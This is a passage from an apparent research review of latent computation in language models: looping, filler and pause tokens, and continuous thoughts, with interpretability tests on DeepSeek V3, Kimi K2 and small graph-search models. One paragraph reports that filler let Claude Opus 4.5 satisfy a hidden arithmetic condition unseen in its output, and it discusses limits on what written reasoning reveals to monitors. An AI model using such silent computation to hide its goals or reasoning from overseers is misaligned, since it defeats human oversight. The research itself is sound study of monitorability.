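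These separate studies suggest that only some tasks reward true iteration, though no single experiment tests this. Following a permutation and finding a path through a masked graph reward it, because each step needs the previous step's result and a rough answer is of little use. Researchers have also found a search circuit in a latent model trained on graphs. For classifying photographs, and probably for predicting most words, an estimate that settles after a few loops is enough.

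Maze-Hard falls between the two. Extra steps help well beyond the training depth, but that gain could come from repeated local corrections to a nearly correct path as easily as from a search that advances in order. Probes for partial paths, followed by transplants between mazes, could distinguish between these explanations.

Object tracking also shows why a gradual rise in accuracy isn't enough to establish what the loops compute. In *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026), the answer improved a little with each pass and a linear probe could read the object's final location more clearly, which resembles refinement. But when the loops could update only some of a story's sentences, updating those on the chain of reasoning worked about as well as updating all of them, while updating only the irrelevant ones barely helped. The passes were therefore combining the relevant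 facts, though these results don't show in what order.

Stability allows a looped model to run for longer, but doesn't ensure that the extra loops help. Blayney and colleagues trained small looped models with a single number, ρ, that sets how strongly the old state carries over. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing, and perplexity rose when the model ran past the 16 loops used in training. With ρ = 0.25, perplexity stayed level but didn't improve. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) attributes worse performance with extra loops to later updates that overwrite useful intermediate states, and proposes keeping the outputs of earlier loops available.

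Very strong convergence could limit what a model can compute by looping. If each loop halves any difference between two states and moves information one hop, the effect of changing a fact ten hops away will have been halved nine times when it first reaches the answer. At most about 1/500 of the original difference would remain. A model that has to follow long chains must preserve some differences for many loops, even if it settles once the chain is complete. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether stable behaviour helps or restricts reasoning.

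## December 2025 to July 2026: large models that use filler without filler training

In 2023, language models that had never trained with filler gained little or nothing from it, but by the end of 2025 some newer models benefited. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs Can Use Filler Tokens or Problem Repeats to Improve (No-CoT) Math Performance*, gave models competition mathematics problems, followed by either filler, such as counting numbers, or further copies of the problem. The models then had to answer immediately, with no written reasoning. Filler raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51%.

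Greenblatt's 2026 follow-up used questions that chain several facts together. For example, finding the birth year of the author whose book a particular film is based on would take three hops. According to Brauer and colleagues' summary, 300 counting tokens raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. They list Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 among the other models that benefit.

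### Repeating the problem

Repeating the problem also raised accuracy in Greenblatt's experiments, but copies add more than positions. Because of the causal mask, a model's computation at each token can use only that token and earlier ones. If a prompt defines five variables and then asks about one of them, the computation at the definitions can't depend on which one the question concerns. In a second copy, the definitions come after the first copy's question, so the model can use the question when processing them. The repeated list in Pfau and colleagues' 2SUM-Transform task had the same advantage.

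*Think Fast* (2026) compared repeating the question with adding filler on a range of benchmarks, again without written reasoning. On average, filler had practically no effect at any length, while repeating the question gave moderate gains for GPT-5.4 and the Claude Opus models. On one benchmark, Monitor Poisoning, filler significantly lowered accuracy. *Think Fast* concludes that these models don't generally lack the kind of computation that filler adds, but benefit somewhat from encoding the question again.

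### Gains in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2

Outside researchers can't inspect the hidden states of Claude or Gemini, so Brauer and colleagues turned to two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its 1 trillion.

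The prompt tells the model to answer immediately and gives five solved examples that contain filler. Then come the new question, the filler and the word "Answer:". Besides adding a number to one recalled fact, the models had to do three other kinds of task:

- add two recalled facts ("What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?")
- find a letter in a recalled name, such as the final letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state
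- solve a system of equations, such as bec = 50 and cad = 2bec − 21, where the question asks for 2cad − 29 and the prompt also defines variables that don't matter.

The table shows accuracy in percent without filler and with it.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | 54 → 72 | – |
| Two-fact addition | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Letter position | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| System of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

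The two models' results on the equations aren't comparable, because Kimi K2 got an easier version with smaller numbers. The gain also varies widely between tasks. DeepSeek V3 gained only three points on two-fact addition. With counting filler, 135 of its 1,500 answers went from wrong to right, but the reported significance level implies that roughly 85 went from right to wrong, so filler often disturbs a computation that would have succeeded without it.

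Filler before the question gave no gain, because under the causal mask those tokens can't attend to the question. The type of filler mattered less than whether its order was familiar. On one-fact addition, dots, counting numbers and the alphabet all helped about equally, while accuracy with scrambled numbers or letters levelled off about ten points lower. Accuracy rose with the length of the filler, then levelled off and eventually fell.

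Kimi K2.5, a later model with reinforcement learning for written reasoning, also benefited from filler. With its written reasoning suppressed, its accuracy rose from 39% to 48% on two-fact addition and from 31% to 46% on the equations. It could also produce the filler itself. In 1,300 attempts, it followed the requested format 927 times and reasoned in words about 1% of the time. When it followed the format, its accuracy on the equations was 28.7% without filler, 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 counting tokens. Selection could still affect these figures, since the model skipped the dots in about a fifth of its attempts, but hidden written reasoning can't explain the gain.

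### Adding tungsten and carbon

Tungsten's atomic number is 74 and carbon's is 6, so the answer to the question above is 80. Brauer and colleagues' tests show where DeepSeek V3 holds these three numbers and how they reach the answer.

They measured attention on the simpler one-fact questions. The position that produces the answer gives 70–90% of its attention to the instructions and solved examples, leaving about 20% for everything else. Without filler, its attention to the question peaks at 15.8%, in layer 40. With filler, that drops to 3–4% in the same layer, and the dots receive 13% if there are ten or 18% if there are a hundred. In the middle layers, the dots give 5–12% of their attention to the question, and later dots also attend to earlier ones. So information from the question reaches the answer mainly through the filler.

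Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the relay carries. On two-fact questions with ten dots, they recorded the most likely number at every layer and position. Among correctly answered questions, the first fact (74 in the tungsten question) was clearest at the word "Filler:", just before the dots, where it was the most likely number in layer 50 in 79% of cases. The second fact (6) was clearest at one of the dots, in layer 51, where it was the most likely number in 58% of cases. The sum was clearest at the answer position, in layer 59, at 88%.

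This layout uses the parallel width that filler provides. Both facts appear at about the same depth but at different positions, and their sum appears several layers later. Without filler, the two facts are harder to read and less clearly separated. But the model may have first computed a number somewhere other than where it is most readable, so the layout doesn't prove that the model looked up carbon at that dot.

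When the model answered wrongly, both facts were usually still present, but their sum was missing. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model retrieved the facts and failed to add them. Retrieval is well supported, but the evidence for failed addition is weaker, because the sum is also the correct answer, and a model about to give a different answer would be expected to show a different number in its last layers. In questions about capital cities, the recalled name was harder to find when the model answered wrongly, so some of those failures probably began with retrieval.

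For the transplant test, suppose a second question asks for sulfur plus carbon, which is 16 + 6 = 22. It differs from the tungsten question only in the first element. The researchers ran DeepSeek V3 on 405 such pairs with 50 dots and transplanted the whole filler region from one question to the other. On average, the other question's answer (22 when the tungsten question receives the transplant) rose from 88th to 18th in the ranking of possible next tokens. The model gave that answer in only 7.4% of pairs. When the questions shared the first element and differed in the second, the rate was 2.8%.

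On the systems of equations, the same intervention changed the answer in 34.7% of pairs, but only 6.4% switched to the other question's answer. Most of the changed answers were correct for neither question. One likely reason is that the original question's tokens were still in place, so the answer position received conflicting information.

These results show that the answer depends on what the filler holds, but they don't show that filler made the answer possible. DeepSeek V3 answers 21% of two-fact questions correctly without filler and 24% with it. It could therefore have found many of its correct answers without filler, which may only have changed how the model reached them. Running the transplant test separately on questions that the model solves only with filler would connect the hidden values more closely to the gain, but Brauer and colleagues didn't do this.

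### One forward pass over more positions

The system of equations has five quantities in a fixed order. In the example, they are the given number (50), its double (100), the value of cad (79), its double (158) and the answer (129). Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to follow such chains in 500 questions, with no filler, with 25 dots and with written reasoning.

Without filler, the whole chain appears at the answer position, with the early quantities in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. With dots, the quantities appear in the same layer order but are spread across the filler positions. With written reasoning, each quantity appears just before the model writes it down. In this respect, filler is more like the model's ordinary forward pass than a silent version of the written steps. Brauer and colleagues caution that they compared averaged pictures for a single task and didn't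 measure how different the underlying algorithms are.

The similarity is expected from the architecture, because dots add no serial depth and the chain has to fit into one pass through the layers with or without them. That makes the jump from 31% to 61% harder to explain, since each step needs the previous result and extra width seems poorly suited to such a problem. The model can evidently complete the chain in one pass some of the time, and filler may make it more reliable. If each of 25 dots held a noisy estimate of 79 with independent errors, averaging the estimates through attention would reduce the error by a factor of five. Alternatively, the dots may separate the useful variables from the irrelevant ones. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

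### Decoding the hidden values

The tests above relied on knowing the intermediate numbers in advance. Brauer and colleagues also built a decoder that doesn't need them. It applies the logit lens at every filler position in the second half of the layers and subtracts the average over all questions, which removes tokens that the format makes likely. It then adds up the remaining scores and passes the 50 highest-scoring tokens to a second language model, the judge, which guesses what the first model was computing without being given the question or the answer.

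One question evidently asked for the sum of the atomic numbers of neptunium and boron, 93 + 5. Its list began with the Chinese character for boron, followed by "Neptune", "filler", "93" and the Chinese for "number five", and it also contained "Np", the symbol for neptunium. Among questions that the model answered correctly, the hidden values were in the first two guesses of the better of two judges in 82–94% of cases, depending on the task and model.

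Without a judge, the range is 35–85%. The lowest figure, 35%, is for two-fact addition in DeepSeek V3, where the two facts have to be the two top-ranked numbers. With the judge, that figure rose to 82%. When Brauer and colleagues removed all words from the list, it fell to 36%. When they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, the judge still named both correct numbers 39% of the time.

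Brauer and colleagues argue that the judge only selects numbers already on the list. The 39% suggests that it sometimes generates them, since a judge that sees "boron" can supply the 5. The names still came from the model's hidden states, but finding a name there doesn't show that the model had retrieved the number. The judge's accuracy dropped to almost zero when the researchers gave it a list from a different question, which rules out general guessing.

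The equations provide cleaner evidence because nonsense variables give a judge no clues. Without any judge, the middle value (79 in the example) was among the two top-ranked numbers in 82% of cases. The starting number (50) was among the top two in only 2% of cases, although it appeared in the prompt, so the dots were not just holding copies of numbers from the question.

These findings limit what written reasoning can show about a model's computation. If a model can work out 79 while it outputs a row of dots, it may also have done steps that are missing from its written reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues report that filler let Claude Opus 4.5 make its output satisfy a hidden arithmetic condition without losing accuracy on the task it was openly given. They don't claim that this would get past a monitor in a realistic setting, and on their tasks filler never matched written reasoning. For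 long problems, the text probably still contains work that the model can't do silently.

The decoder shows that the hidden states can supply some of the missing information, but only for simple values. Every task had an intermediate result with a short name, such as a number or a city. Brauer and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for a goal or a plan, or for a model trained to conceal its computation.

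### Where the results conflict

An earlier attempt to find a filler gain in DeepSeek V3 failed. That result doesn't necessarily contradict the later gains, which depend heavily on the task. In a test of a few hundred questions, the 30-point gain on the equations would be obvious, but a three-point gain like the one on two-fact addition would be hard to tell from noise.

Qwen 3 480B, a mixture-of-experts model of comparable scale, improved from 43% to 47% on letter positions and gained nothing on addition. In the smaller Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues found that the benefit depended on the task, the filler and the number of solved examples. All 17 kinds of filler helped it count variables in code and none helped with nested arithmetic, while multiplication sometimes improved and sometimes got worse. Random numbers and the digits of pi hurt multiplication when the prompt had no examples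 but helped when it had ten. The fillers that worked best without examples hurt performance with ten.

Some large effects of filler come from changes in the format of a model's answers, not from extra computation. Qwen3.5-397B solved 90.6% of multiplication problems without filler, but almost none when the filler was a list of animals, fruits or colours, because it produced long text instead of short answers. Filler could also raise accuracy by making a model follow the answer format more closely.

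The choice of tasks may also explain why *Think Fast* found no overall effect while Baherwani and colleagues found gains of up to 13 points among 13 models. Baherwani and colleagues chose short problems so that filler would add a lot of computation relative to the question. A long question already gives the model many positions to compute in. Averaging over benchmarks would also hide a gain that appears on only a few kinds of problem.

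The claim that small models benefit most is harder to reconcile with the other findings. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) tested models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, without examples in the prompt. They inserted 16 to 8,192 tokens of six kinds of filler, including spaces, full stops and line breaks. The smallest model had the largest gain, 12.4 points. The table shows percent accuracy on ARC-Challenge science questions with spaces as filler.

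| Model | No filler | 64 spaces | 256 spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 42.7 | 53.0 | 52.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 74.9 | 73.9 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.6 | 80.3 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92.2 | 92.2 | 90.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95.2 | 95.1 | 95.2 |

The table only weakly supports Jang and colleagues' suggestion that filler makes up for a small model's limited capacity. The two largest models had little room to improve, and the second-smallest model got slightly worse. The largest reported gain also comes from the best of many combinations of filler type and length, so a fresh test would probably show a smaller gain.

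Jang and colleagues' scoring method allows another explanation, because it compares only the probabilities of the answer letters. A small model may favour one letter regardless of the question, and if filler weakens that preference, accuracy will rise without any additional reasoning. They also found that the filler attends to relevant words in the question, but this doesn't show that the answer depends on that attention. They didn't run a transplant test or block the filler from attending to the question.

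The evidence for computation in filler is therefore much stronger for DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 than for these small models. Both results may be right about accuracy, with filler helping for different reasons. Baherwani and colleagues cite Shi and colleagues (2025), who trace such gains to shifts in the feed-forward layers' activations and reproduce the gains by changing those activations directly. This fits a general effect better than computation on a particular question.

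### How next-token loss trains a position for later ones

As far as is publicly known, none of these models was specifically rewarded in training for using filler. But ordinary pretraining does reward a model for computing things before it needs them. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) separates this reward from the one for predicting the next token.

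A transformer uses the same weights at every position, but suppose that each position i had its own copy, θ_i. Let ℓ_j be the loss on the prediction made at position j. The total gradient is then

Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∂ℓ_j/∂θ_i.

The terms with j = i train each position to predict its own next token. The terms with j > i train it to compute something that a later position can use, even if this doesn't improve its own prediction. Wu and colleagues call this pre-caching. At the third of ten dots, the next token is easy to predict, so the j = i term is close to zero and most of the training signal at that position comes from later predictions, through attention.

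A position can also help later ones by accident, when the features that predict the next word are also the ones later positions need. Wu and colleagues call these features breadcrumbs. To separate this effect from deliberate preparation, they trained "myopic" models, removing all the terms with j > i. Any gap in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one measures the benefit of that preparation.

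They first built a task in which computing ahead is useful. Each position receives a random number x and usually has to return it. With probability p, it must instead return the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions. A model can compute each sine in advance, at the position where the number appears, or compute all ten when it needs the sum. With p = 0.01, there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will need a given sine. The ordinary two-layer model still learned to compute each sine in advance, and a linear probe could read it at the position where the number appeared. The model's normalised loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always returns zero.

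In natural text, preparation mattered much less. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 had a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use information from earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so breadcrumbs alone provided about 94% of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues also finetuned Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size. They conclude that larger models prepare more for later tokens.

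They also tested filler directly by training GPT-2-sized models to multiply numbers of up to five digits. They wrote the digits in reverse order and padded each number with zeros to either five or ten digits. The last five zeros of a ten-digit number carry no information, so they act as filler. The longer padding made the ordinary model more accurate and the myopic model substantially less accurate, so the extra positions helped only when the gradient from later predictions could reach them.

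This is the clearest evidence that next-token loss can teach a model to compute over filler without step supervision. Filler-only training may have worked here and failed on 3SUM because a product gives the model a target for every digit instead of a single true-or-false answer. But these models saw the same padding in all ten million training examples, so the experiment can't show that ordinary text would teach a model to use dots.

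How far ahead a model prepares seems to depend on its training data. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much the hidden states before an output reveal about later tokens. In models trained on sequences from an artificial grammar, the hidden states mostly revealed the next few tokens. In models trained to find paths, where a good first step depends on the whole route, they also revealed a lot about distant tokens, even when the models were trained only with next-token loss.

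### Scale, repetitive text and reasoning data

Preparation for later tokens explains how pretraining could teach a model to use filler, but not why only some models learned to. Scale is one possible reason. The growing gap in the Pythia models suggests this, although the largest one tested has less than a tenth of the parameters that DeepSeek V3 uses per token. But scale alone can't be enough, because the assistant model that gained nothing from dots in 2023 had 175 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 480B gained little in 2026.

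Another candidate is repetitive text. Web pages and documents contain rows of dots, numbered lists, blank lines and tables, sometimes just before something hard to predict. In a table of contents, a row of dots separates a chapter's title from its page number. The next dot is easy to predict, so a model can work on the later token without getting worse at predicting the dots. The weaker results with scrambled filler fit this explanation, since scrambled numbers are less common and harder to predict.

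Baherwani and colleagues' results with random numbers partly fit this explanation. They used the same random sequence for every problem, and the sequence helped when the prompt contained ten examples, which let the model predict it by copying. Predictability doesn't explain why other fillers became harmful with ten examples.

Written reasoning in the training data could also have taught the models to use filler. A model trained on many worked solutions learns to retrieve useful results from the positions between a question and its answer, and it might do this even when those positions hold dots. Training on written pair sums had this effect in the 3SUM experiments. Reinforcement learning for reasoning isn't necessary, since DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 didn't have it, and Kimi K2.5 gained about as much as Kimi K2. The layout of the equations is mild evidence against this explanation, because the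 values in the filler followed the order of a single forward pass rather than the order of the written steps.

Direct training hasn't settled the question either. After Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning, it produced some kinds of filler much more often than others, but the filler gave no lasting benefit.

Jang and colleagues provide the only evidence on when the ability appears. They tested saved checkpoints of OLMo 2 13B on ARC-Challenge with 64 line breaks as filler. For most of pretraining, the filler lowered accuracy. Accuracy with filler caught up with accuracy without it, and slightly passed it, only in the middle to late part of the second stage, which makes up the last 5–10% of pretraining. During instruction tuning, accuracy was about one point higher with filler than without it at every checkpoint. The gain is small, and checkpoints from one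 run aren't independent. The second stage also uses a different mix of text, so the timing can't separate the effects of more training and different data.

Researchers could test the explanations more directly by training models of the same size on text with and without long repetitive stretches, or with and without written solutions, and then running the equations task and its transplant test on each. They could test the role of preparation by taking a model that already benefits from filler and finetuning it myopically, without the gradient from later tokens. If the model lost the benefit but kept its other abilities, that gradient would be needed at least to maintain the benefit.

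## 2026: pause tokens and latent recurrence under the same loss

### How many steps a single pass learns from answers

A chain of steps that a model computes over filler has to fit into one pass through the layers, so it matters how long a chain a single pass can learn to carry out. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured this without extra steps, using star graphs that have a source node in the middle and several branches of equal length. The prompt lists the edges in random order, then names the source and a target at the end of one branch. The model has to answer with the first node on the way to the target.

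Suppose a graph has three branches from the source S, which are S–a–b–c, S–d–e–f and S–g–h–i, and the target is f. Tracing back from f leads to e and then to d, which is next to S, so the answer is d. Xu and colleagues call this depth 3. A model that traces back only as far as e still has to guess among a, d and g, so learning part of the method gives no better accuracy than chance.

Each model trained on one depth at a time, with a loss on the answer alone. A depth counted as learned if accuracy was clearly above chance for at least one of five branch counts between 2 and 10.

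| Model | Training problems | Greatest depth learned |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters, random weights) | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |

OpenAI doesn't offer finetuning for GPT-5.4, but that model reached depth 7 with three solved examples in the prompt and depth 5 with none.

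The limits are less sharp than they appear in the table. At depth 5, Qwen3 32B learned graphs with four and five branches but not those with two or three, which should be no harder. GPT-4o failed only with four branches. Luck in individual training runs probably contributed, so repeated runs might raise some of these limits. The larger models were also trained on far fewer problems, although Xu and colleagues report that more data didn't help the open models.

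A shortage of layers doesn't explain the failures. The small transformer had eight layers, and versions with 16 or 32 still failed at depth 4. With two branches, the eight-layer model learned depth 6 when training started with the written path and gradually removed it. All the large models that Xu and colleagues trained on written paths solved depth 20 after about 20 updates.

When trained on answers, the model first learned to name any neighbour of the source, which gives chance accuracy. It then either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or memorised its training graphs. A model that had found the method could handle depths at which direct training failed. Qwen3 32B stayed above chance up to depth 8 after training at depth 5, but never beat chance when trained directly at depth 6.

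Models find the method much more easily when they train on a mix of shallow and deep problems. Xu and colleagues cite Saparov and colleagues (2025), who found that small transformers trained on such a mix learned to search at least 15 steps ahead in a single pass. A short search is enough to solve the shallow problems, and the model can then extend it to deeper ones.

### Five versions of one model

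In *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) used such a mixture to compare pause tokens with continuous thoughts. Their task extends ProsQA. Each fact, such as "A is B", is an edge in a directed graph, and only one of two candidate nodes can be reached from a given root. Training used 400,000 problems with paths of 3 to 6 hops, and the harder test used paths of 7 to 12 hops.

All five versions started from random weights and had four layers, with hidden vectors of 256 numbers. The direct model answers immediately. The written-reasoning model first writes out the shortest path, as it learned to do from examples. The pause model processes six identical pause tokens before answering. The two latent models each produce six continuous thoughts, beginning with the last-layer vector at the end of the question. In the full-latent model, the answer can attend to both the question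 and the thoughts. In the bottleneck model, the thoughts can attend to the question, but the answer can attend only to the thoughts.

The model was trained with a next-token loss on the question and answer tokens. This is not strictly an answer-only loss, but it gives no target for a pause or a thought. Training used no curriculum, and gradients ran back through all six thoughts.

| Model | 3–6 hops | 7–12 hops | Edge counts that sway the answer |
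|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Lowest, varies between runs | Well below the latent models | Edges entering the candidates |
| Written reasoning | High, but falls with more hops | Lowest | Edges at the root's neighbours |
| Pause tokens | Nearly as good as the latent models | Well below the latent models | Edges entering the candidates |
| Full-latent | Almost perfect | Second highest | Little effect |
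| Bottleneck | Almost perfect | Highest | Little effect |

Continuous thoughts became useful here without step supervision. Pauses also helped, but only within the training range. The written-reasoning model had the most detailed supervision but did worst on long paths. Its training examples had no paths longer than six hops, so part of its difficulty may have been writing longer ones.

### Counting edges instead of following them

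In the training graphs, the correct candidate tended to have fewer edges entering it than the wrong one. To test whether the models relied on this, Cheng and Zhang built pairs of problems that differed only in where one or two irrelevant edges ended. These edges entered the correct candidate in one version and the wrong candidate in the other. The path and the right answer stayed the same.

The direct and pause models were much less accurate when the correct candidate had more incoming edges, while the latent models' accuracy changed far less. In a second set of pairs, which varied the edges around the root's neighbours, only the written-reasoning model was strongly affected. It tended to start its path at the neighbour with fewer incoming and more outgoing edges, even when that neighbour did not lead to the correct candidate.

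Cheng and Zhang trace these cues to the way ProsQA generates its graphs, although they write earlier, in their description of the task, that no superficial feature reveals the answer. They randomised the names, the order of the facts and the order of the candidates, which removes some easy cues but does not change the edge counts. High accuracy on 3 to 6 hops is therefore weak evidence that a model searches the graph.

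The cues also complicate the harder test, because its graphs are built differently, with two separate paths of equal length and extra edges added only to nodes off the paths. Both candidates then have exactly one incoming edge, so the test removes the cue that the pause model relied on and lengthens the paths at the same time. Some of the pause model's drop in accuracy may come from the missing cue rather than the extra hops. Running all five models on new graphs of 3 to 6 hops, built the same way as those in the harder test, would separate the two effects.

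### A search that moves from thought to thought

The latent models evidently do something other than counting edges. Cheng and Zhang's evidence points to a forward search, which starts at the root and repeatedly follows outgoing edges. Suppose the facts are

A is B, A is C, B is D, C is E, D is F

P is Q, Q is R, R is S

and the question is whether A is F or S. At one hop per step, the search goes as follows.

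| Step | Nodes in the current state | Facts that match | Nodes retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A is B, A is C | B, C |
| 2 | B, C | B is D, C is E | D, E |
| 3 | D, E | D is F | F |
| 4 | F | None | F matches a candidate |

Cheng and Zhang looked for this pattern by checking whether problems with similar sets of current nodes also produced similar hidden states. In the latent models, the match moved to later thoughts as the search got deeper, most consistently in the bottleneck model. The direct and pause models showed almost no such shift.

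Stronger evidence comes from a transplant test. Suppose the facts "B is D" and "Q is R" swap endings to become "B is R" and "Q is D". The path from A now runs through B and R to S, so the answer changes, but every node keeps the same number of edges. After one hop, both versions of the problem have reached B and C, so swapping their states should have no effect. After two hops, the original has reached D and E, while the altered version has reached R and E. If the altered state replaces the original one at that point, the search follows the original fact "R is S" to S.

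In the bottleneck model, transplanting an early thought changed the answer only if the altered edges were near the root. Changes deeper in the graph took effect only when a later thought was transplanted. On 8-hop problems with an altered edge at depth 4, the most effective transplant raised the share of answers matching the altered graph by 69.9 percentage points. The pattern was less clear in the full-latent model.

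The effect was absent in the pause model, but this may be weak evidence about what its pauses computed. Cheng and Zhang describe the transplant as replacing the vectors that the model feeds back, and a pause model feeds none back. Swapping the pauses' keys and values, as Brauer and colleagues did with dots in DeepSeek V3, would be a fairer test.

Six thoughts are enough for many 12-hop problems, so the search doesn't advance exactly one hop per thought. The bottleneck model kept its accuracy with five or seven thoughts. The full-latent model was sensitive to using five thoughts, and the pause model was sensitive to using seven pauses.

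### Eight components out of twenty

Each of the four layers has four attention heads and one feed-forward network (the small network that follows attention), so 20 components produce each new thought. To find the ones that matter, Cheng and Zhang replaced a component's output with its average over many problems, which erases anything specific to the current graph. They removed components one by one in this way for as long as the model still chose the same candidate in at least 90% of cases and its preference between the candidates stayed close to the original.

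The selection kept eight of the twenty components. On problems not used in the selection, the reduced model agreed with the full one 90.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 52.7% when the researchers kept only the other twelve components, and 55.8% when they kept eight chosen at random. The reduced model also reproduced most of the transplant effect, with a peak of 63.9 points. The selection applied only to the updates from one thought to the next. Reading the question and producing the answer still used the whole network.

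One attention head in the last layer does the lookup. Cheng and Zhang found that changing the left side of a fact such as "B is D" affected the answer mainly through that head's keys, which determine where it attends, while changing the right side affected it mainly through the head's values, which determine what it retrieves. So a thought that represents B attends to "B is D" and retrieves D. The last layer's feed-forward network and the residual connection around it then help write D into the next thought.

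Three heads in the same layer compare the thought with the candidates. Replacing their queries with ones from a search that started at P weakened the model's preference for the right candidate. Giving the candidates keys from a graph in which F and S were swapped also weakened it. Making both changes restored the preference, because the search from P then led to the candidate marked as its end. The candidates come after the facts in the prompt, so their positions can already contain information about the paths that lead to them. This may be one reason the model can cover two hops per thought.

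Cui and colleagues had found that thoughts could represent several possibilities at once without carrying out a structured search. The methods they tested all learned from written reasoning, but a model trained without it did develop a structured search. This result comes from one small model on one kind of graph, and the detailed evidence covers only the bottleneck version.

### What the comparison leaves unequal

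All five versions have the same number of layers and the same training budget, but the latent models apply 4 + 6 × 4 = 28 layers in sequence before the first answer token, while the pause model applies four. The pause model's six pauses add some parallel width to a prompt that already has well over a hundred positions.

Four layers leave little room for a general search over 12 hops. Even if each layer doubled the length of the paths found so far, getting from 1 hop to 12 would take all four, and the model first has to connect the two names in each fact. The pause model may have relied on edge counts because it couldn't compute anything better with four layers. In that case, the result shows the value of serial depth but is little evidence of whether training can teach a model to use pauses.

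Depth alone isn't sufficient, since the written-reasoning model also gained serial depth with every token it wrote and did worst on long paths. Reusing the same weights may matter as much, because a lookup that works for the second hop is then available for the tenth. A useful control would loop a model's four layers seven times over the question, with no thoughts or pauses, giving it the same depth and parameters as the latent models. Cheng and Zhang leave looped transformers to future work. A pause model with 28 separate layers would also match the depth, but it would have to learn the lookup again in different layers, and extra layers didn't help on the star graphs.

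The bottleneck also changes the training signal. Suppose the prompt has about 150 tokens and attention is initially uniform. In the full-latent model, each thought gets a weight of about 0.006 when the model produces the answer. In the bottleneck model, six thoughts share all the weight, so each gets about 0.17, and the gradient that reaches it through attention is about 25 times larger. More importantly, the model can't learn a route from the question to the answer that bypasses the thoughts.

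The thoughts may not carry out a search, even though the answer has to pass through them. The first thought comes from a complete pass over the question, so it could already contain the answer and the other five could just copy it. The transplant results rule this out as a general explanation. The bottleneck can't explain the whole advantage over pauses, because the full-latent model did nearly as well on long paths without it.

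The experiments lack a pause model with the same restriction, in which the answer can attend only to the final vectors of six pauses. Comparing it with the bottleneck model would show how much recurrence adds when both models have to use their extra steps.

### Why thoughts worked here and failed elsewhere

In earlier experiments, continuous thoughts without step supervision gave no benefit. The settings differ in several ways at once.

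| Study | Starting weights | Task | Can the answer see the question? | Result with thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Pretrained GPT-2 | Maths problems, ProntoQA, ProsQA | Yes | No gain |
| Chen and colleagues | Pretrained GPT-2 | Maths problems | Yes | No gain |
| *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, no curriculum | Random | Graphs, 3–16 hops | Yes | Chance |
| Cheng and Zhang, full-latent | Random | Graphs, 3–6 hops | Yes | Almost perfect |
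| Cheng and Zhang, bottleneck | Random | Graphs, 3–6 hops | No | Almost perfect |

Access to the question can't fully explain the result, because the full-latent model had that access and succeeded. The difference between graphs and arithmetic can't fully explain it either, because Hao and colleagues' latent thoughts also failed on ProsQA. Random weights are also not enough, as the third row shows.

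The third row shows the most informative failure. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* used pairs of identical trees and placed the two candidates at the same point in each, so edge counts couldn't reveal the answer. When trained on the full range of distances, which averaged 8.3 hops, the model performed at chance. With a curriculum that began at two hops and added a hop and a thought whenever accuracy was high enough, the same network reached 99.9%. The curriculum without thoughts reached only 49.0%, so the model needed both the curriculum and the thoughts.

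Even without a bottleneck, the model also came to depend on its thoughts. Replacing up to the first eight with noise barely affected accuracy if the researchers restored the original last thought, but accuracy collapsed when the noise carried through to the last thought. The training did need another safeguard against shortcuts, so the researchers hid the two candidates in three quarters of the training examples. Otherwise, the model stalled at copying one of them.

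The range of difficulty is thus the most plausible reason the two graph studies got different results. Cheng and Zhang's problems had at most six hops, and training on the shorter ones could reward an early version of the search. But they also used four times as many graphs, a different network and a higher learning rate, and their graphs contained usable cues. Training the full-latent model on 6-hop problems alone would test this explanation. If the model failed there but succeeded on the mixture, the short problems would be acting as a curriculum.

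A curriculum over difficulty can also help on tasks other than graphs. In the same study, a one-layer model learned the parity of ten hidden positions among 20 bits by starting with one varying bit and adding a bit and a thought in each phase. The method also worked on multi-digit addition. Training on answers can therefore teach a model to use thoughts for arithmetic, at least when each new problem adds one regular step to a procedure the model has already learned. Maths word problems rarely have such a regular structure.

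Pretraining may add a different obstacle by making it easier to bypass the thoughts. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, trained models on ProsQA with step supervision and then removed the thoughts. Accuracy fell by at most one point in four pretrained models. In two models trained from random weights, it fell from 94.5% to 13.8% in the one with two layers and from 91.2% to 34.1% in the one as large as GPT-2.

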